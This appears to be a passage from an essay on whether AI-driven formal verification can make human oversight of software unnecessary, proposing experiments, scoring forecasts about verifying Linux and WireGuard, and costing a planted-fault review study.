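Companies can also write human authority into the rules for their own models. Microsoft AI released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation on 14 September 2026. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the code aims to keep people in meaningful control and will guide models from 2027. In an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models.

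*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the draft sets boundaries for the behaviour of Microsoft's own models and that its core philosophy is to put people first. This is a statement of values, not a claim about what proofs can do. Keeping people in control would presumably mean that a refund agent had to stop when its owner told it to, even if it could prove that continuing would keep every customer under the cap.

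## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

No experiment can test whether the shop's owner is entitled to set the refund cap. But the claim that a person must also check the system while it operates depends partly on people catching faults that machines miss, and researchers can measure that. As the tools improve, defenders of human checking should expect people to go on catching such faults, while advocates of automation should expect people to catch fewer and fewer, until a person adds less than another AI reviewer would.

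The predictions differ for each sense of "incomplete":

| Why verification is incomplete | If people remain necessary as checkers | If machines can take over |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm settles every case | People settle some programs that AI provers can't | AI provers settle every program that people can |
| A proof takes too much work | Experts still have to rescue many proofs | Expert hours per proof fall towards zero |
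| The specification or world model omits something | The share of faults that only people catch levels off above zero | That share keeps falling |
| Nobody has settled the standard | The owner's decisions keep surprising the AI | The AI predicts them as well as the owner could |

A test of the last prediction should account for the fact that owners aren't perfectly consistent. The shop could ask its owner to decide 200 unusual claims, then decide them again a month later. If the owner gives the same answer 90% of the time, an AI system that correctly predicts 90% of the answers does about as well as asking the owner again. The owner would still have the authority to decide, but the shop would learn little by asking.

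For omissions, a few years of decline in what human reviewers add won't be enough to tell the two views apart. When researchers gave human and AI reviewers the same 1,000 open-source changes in 2026, people added about ten percentage points to what the best AI reviewer caught. If that figure drops to 6 the next year and 4 the year after, it could be shrinking by about 37% a year towards zero, or it could be approaching a floor of 2, with the distance to the floor halving each year. The fourth result would be about 2.5 in the first case and 3 in the second, which is too small a difference to distinguish them. The difference would be clearer by the sixth result, which would be about 1 in the first case and 2.25 in the second.

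### Where verified systems fail

Past failures provide some evidence. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two cryptographic libraries. Nine were in code that had no proof, including a byte-order error that caused decryption failures in Signal. According to Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, the developers of HACL*, another cryptographic library, twice found bugs in their specifications between 2017 and 2026. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany the library's 135,000 lines of generated code.

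This pattern favours automation, since AI can extend proofs to code that lacks them. But software written and specified by AI may fail in other ways. *Prover is the judge* (2026) describes security software, written by an AI coding agent, that passed 49,280 proof obligations but still had three defects. In one case, the agent wrote an encoder that was correct only for the smallest version of an encryption scheme. The specification contained the same mistake, so every proof succeeded. An automatic check still exposed the defect by comparing the program's output with known answers published by NIST, the American standards agency.

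Finding faults in the proof tools themselves does not require human inspection either. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes using an AI model to search five such tools and finding confirmed soundness bugs in four.

To decide between the two views, investigators would need to record where each failure began, who or what found it, and whether an AI reviewer had access to the same information. They should compare the number of failures per system, because shares can mislead. If 10 of 100 failures come from specifications one year and 8 of 20 a few years later, in the same number of systems, the share has risen from 10% to 40% even though specifications have become slightly safer.

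Cryptography is also an unusually favourable field, with official standards and published test answers. The shop's refund policy has neither.

### Does human review shrink or only move?

People who expect AI to take over the proofs disagree about whether reviewing specifications will also take less work. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* says that finding out what existing software is for is an enormous problem. Much of this information is scattered across e-mails, bug reports and tweets, and the people who use a program may not know everything it does.

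The computer scientist Adam Chlipala replies in the comments that this won't matter much in the long term. His example is the control software of a nuclear power plant, whose original designers are no longer available to explain it. AI could redesign the whole plant around the simpler specification of producing electricity safely, instead of reconstructing the software's requirements. Proofs about whole systems also expose mistakes in the specifications of their parts. If the shop asks for a proof that no customer's total exceeds 500 euros, an AI system can't complete it with a gate that only limits each payment, so the mistake in the gate's rule can be found without anyone reading that rule.

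This would leave people with fewer specifications to read, but they would still have to read the top-level ones carefully. "Safely" has no formal definition yet, and the proof about totals would not show that the cap is unfair to a hotel with ten broken lamps.

Another commenter thinks specification is easy if engineers draw the boundaries in the right places. A sandbox, for example, is a closed area in which untrusted programs can run, and its rule can be as short as "no program in the sandbox can write to any file outside it". This rule doesn't cover reading files or sending data over the network, so someone or something still has to notice what it leaves out.

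A useful measure would be the total human time spent on each system, including reading specifications, answering the AI's questions and dealing with faults found later. Human review has shrunk if that total falls and later faults don't increase, but it has only moved if engineers use the hours they save on checking code to read specifications.

Better tools may reduce the time verification takes without removing the person from it. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes verifying a cryptographic protocol, which took only one to two times as long as writing the paper about it. The team found most of the issues it reports only after building a tool that made the formal text easier to audit.

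If people can leave specifications to machines anywhere, they should be able to do so in Keystone, a project funded by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the project, in which researchers at Imperial College London, EPFL and elsewhere want to prove the correctness of software that runs language models for many customers at once. The main specification is unusually clean, because a language model computes its next token as an exact function of its weights and the preceding text. But the researchers also worry about keeping one customer's queries separate from another's and preventing an attacker from shutting the service down. That function covers neither, so each needs its own specification.

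### Scoring the forecasts

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He was right that proofs would take less work, as the results for 123 open-source libraries and for Signal show. He also expected proof work to become fully automatic within a few years. Some projects have come close, but experts still guide others.

It's less clear that verification has become mainstream. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports complete proofs for two cryptographic algorithms that test versions of Windows use. Apple has checked encryption code against official specifications, according to AppleInsider's *How Apple turned to math to defend against next-gen attacks on encryption*. These products are important, but cryptography was one of the few fields that used formal verification before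 AI made it cheaper. The tools Apple used, such as Isabelle and Cryptol, are also older than today's language models. Proofs for ordinary business software, such as the refund shop's, would be better evidence.

Kleppmann gave no date beyond "the foreseeable future", so his forecast can't clearly fail. A testable version might be that by the end of 2028, a tenth of new commercial software projects will reject any change that breaks a proof.

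Even that would be a poor test of whether people are needed, because companies can ignore a good proof for reasons that have nothing to do with human judgement. Kleppmann suspects that culture will soon hold verification back more than technology. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives other reasons for slow adoption. For example, miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections, took ten years to develop but remains far less popular than the unverified OpenSSL. The two offer different functions to other programs, so programs that use OpenSSL would have to be rewritten to use miTLS.

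The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made a bolder forecast in June 2026, that verification would reach compilers, the Linux kernel and major chips by 2027. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is far more pessimistic about projects of this size. From limited data, it estimates that the work of proof grows with the square of a program's length. With seL4 as the reference, at about 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, a program of n lines would take

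20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years.

Linux has about 40 million lines, so the formula gives 320 million person-years to verify it. A 2008 estimate put the work of writing the kernel at 7,500 person-years. AI would have to make verification about 43,000 times faster to bring it down to that figure. According to the post, the most plausible speed-up over the next few years is 3 to 10 times. That would rule out verifying whole operating systems and favour projects well below 500,000 lines.

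The assumption that work grows with the square of the code's length matters more than the speed-up. If engineers could divide Linux into parts the size of seL4 and verify each separately, the work would grow in proportion to length. Verifying 4,000 parts would take 80,000 person-years, and AI would have to be only about 11 times faster. The seL4 figures also come from proving nearly everything the kernel should do. Proving only that Linux never makes a certain kind of memory error would take less work.

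The forecast needs a definition of "verified" before anybody can score it. CompCert, a verified C compiler, already exists but presumably doesn't count. If AI verified the whole Linux kernel by the end of 2027, the pessimistic estimate would be badly wrong and proof labour would hardly be an obstacle any more. But we would learn little about the need for human oversight unless we also knew who wrote and reviewed the specification.

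Expert surveys can't replace such tests, because they measure what specialists believe. Irving also surveyed formal-methods experts in 2026, with Sarma, Steratore and Bhatt. Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) put 30 questions to 130 experts, including three Turing Award winners, in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*. Even in a random sample of that size, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 9 points. These experts were not a random sample, and the choice of experts affects the answer. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, for instance, describes many of the field's senior figures as sceptical about AI.

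Research priorities also differ from forecasts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It predicts that AI coding agents will make such proofs easier to produce, but acknowledges that the proofs can't remove every risk.

### A test on 1,200 lines of Linux

One project is meant to be informative whether or not it succeeds. It concerns WireGuard, software built into Linux that encrypts connections between computers. Two computers start a connection with a handshake, in which they exchange messages to agree on secret keys. WireGuard's *Formal Verification* describes an existing proof, by Jason Donenfeld and Kevin Milner, that the protocol keeps keys secret and protects earlier messages if someone later steals a key. The proof covers only the protocol's design, so the C code in Linux could still contain mistakes.

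Galois' *High Voltage* describes a plan to verify about 1,200 lines of that code with AI. RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology conceived and funded the project. Galois plans to use established tools in Rocq, while the company Math, Inc. attempts the same task with newer tools in Lean. At seL4's rate of half a person-day per line, the work would take 600 person-days, but the project aims to finish it in days or weeks.

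If the verification succeeds, it will produce a machine-checked proof that the code follows the protocol and has no memory errors. If it fails, the teams will publish an account of exactly where the tools, methods or AI fell short. In late August 2026, Galois still described the verification as future work.

Success would show that AI can quickly verify a small piece of widely used code, which both sides of the debate could accept. It would reveal less about specifications, because the WireGuard protocol already defines what the handshake should do. Failure might reveal more, depending on the cause. If the Rocq team succeeds and the Lean team doesn't, the newer tools are probably the cause. If both teams fail because nobody can say what some part of the kernel code is supposed to do, that would be evidence of a problem that more proving power can't solve.

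### Planting faults on purpose

An experiment could measure what human reviewers add to automated checks. Suppose researchers take 1,000 sound specifications and make a faulty copy of each, for example by changing a limit on a customer's total into a limit on each payment. They run the best automated checks, including AI reviewers, on all 2,000. The checks pass every sound specification and catch 980 of the faulty ones. Human reviewers then examine the 1,020 that passed, without knowing which are faulty. They catch 6 of the 20 remaining faulty specifications but also reject 10 sound ones.

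People have caught six of the 20 faults that the machines missed, or 30%. Twenty faults are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 12% to 54%.

To estimate a rate near 30% to within 5 percentage points, the researchers would need about

1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 323

missed faults. As the checks miss only 2% of planted faults, that means planting about 16,000. If better checks missed only 0.2%, it would take about 160,000. The better automated checking becomes, the harder it is to find out whether people still add anything. Researchers could reduce the number by planting only the kinds of fault that machines tend to miss, but the result would then apply only to those kinds.

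Whether the reviewers help also depends on how much loss each kind of mistake causes. Let F be the loss from a fault that nobody catches and R the loss from rejecting a sound specification. Leaving wages aside, the reviewers are worth having if 6F > 10R, which means F must be more than about 1.7 times R. Because the catch rate is uncertain, the true threshold could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 4.2 times R.

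Suppose a missed fault costs 5,000 euros, about the cost of refunding ten lamps, and a wrong rejection costs 300 euros in delays. The reviewers then prevent 30,000 euros in losses and cause 3,000 euros in delays. But if each of the 1,020 reviews takes half an hour at 60 euros an hour, wages come to 30,600 euros, and the shop would be 3,600 euros better off without the reviewers. For a drug pump, where a missed fault might cost millions, the same reviewers would save far more than they cost.

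Half of the specifications in this experiment are faulty, which is probably far more than in everyday work. If only one in ten were faulty, there would be 9,000 sound specifications for every 1,000 faulty ones. At the same error rates, reviewers would wrongly reject 90 sound specifications for every 6 faults they caught. For review to break even, a missed fault would have to cost 15 times as much as a wrong rejection, again not counting wages.

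The experiment also needs, for comparison, an AI reviewer from a different developer that gets the same 1,020 specifications, documents and chance to question the owner. If it caught four of the six faults that people caught, only two of the 20 faults (10%, with an interval from about 1% to 32%) would have needed a person.

Researchers could repeat the test every year with new faults to see whether the human share levels off. They could never show that it had reached zero. Even if people caught none of 300 missed faults, their true catch rate could still be as high as 1%. Both sides should therefore agree beforehand on a rate below which human checking would no longer be worthwhile.

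Another weakness of planted faults is that someone has to think of them first. Expert reviewers overlooked the missing equation in Zcash for four years, and nobody could have planted it without knowing about that kind of omission. To study such faults, researchers could ask people and AI systems to record their objections to real specifications now, seal the records, and compare them with the failures discovered over the next five years. This would be slow, but it would test reviewers on faults that nobody had chosen.

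### What no experiment can settle

Some parts of the argument don't depend on this kind of evidence. Turing's theorem would still be true if AI provers settled every program anyone cared about, and Proposition 1 would still apply to Ms Keller and the thief. Experiments can only show how often useful systems run into these limits, and whether a person, a sensor or a different design gets around them.

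Experiments also cannot settle whether the need for human oversight is structural. If people still caught 2% of faults after ten years, a better tool might catch those faults in the eleventh. A long plateau in that share would make the structural claim more believable, and a steady fall would make it less believable, but neither would prove anything about all future tools.

The claim about authority doesn't depend on how many of the 20 faults the reviewers catch. An experiment could show that an AI system chooses caps that leave owners and customers more satisfied, but that result wouldn't settle who is entitled to choose them.
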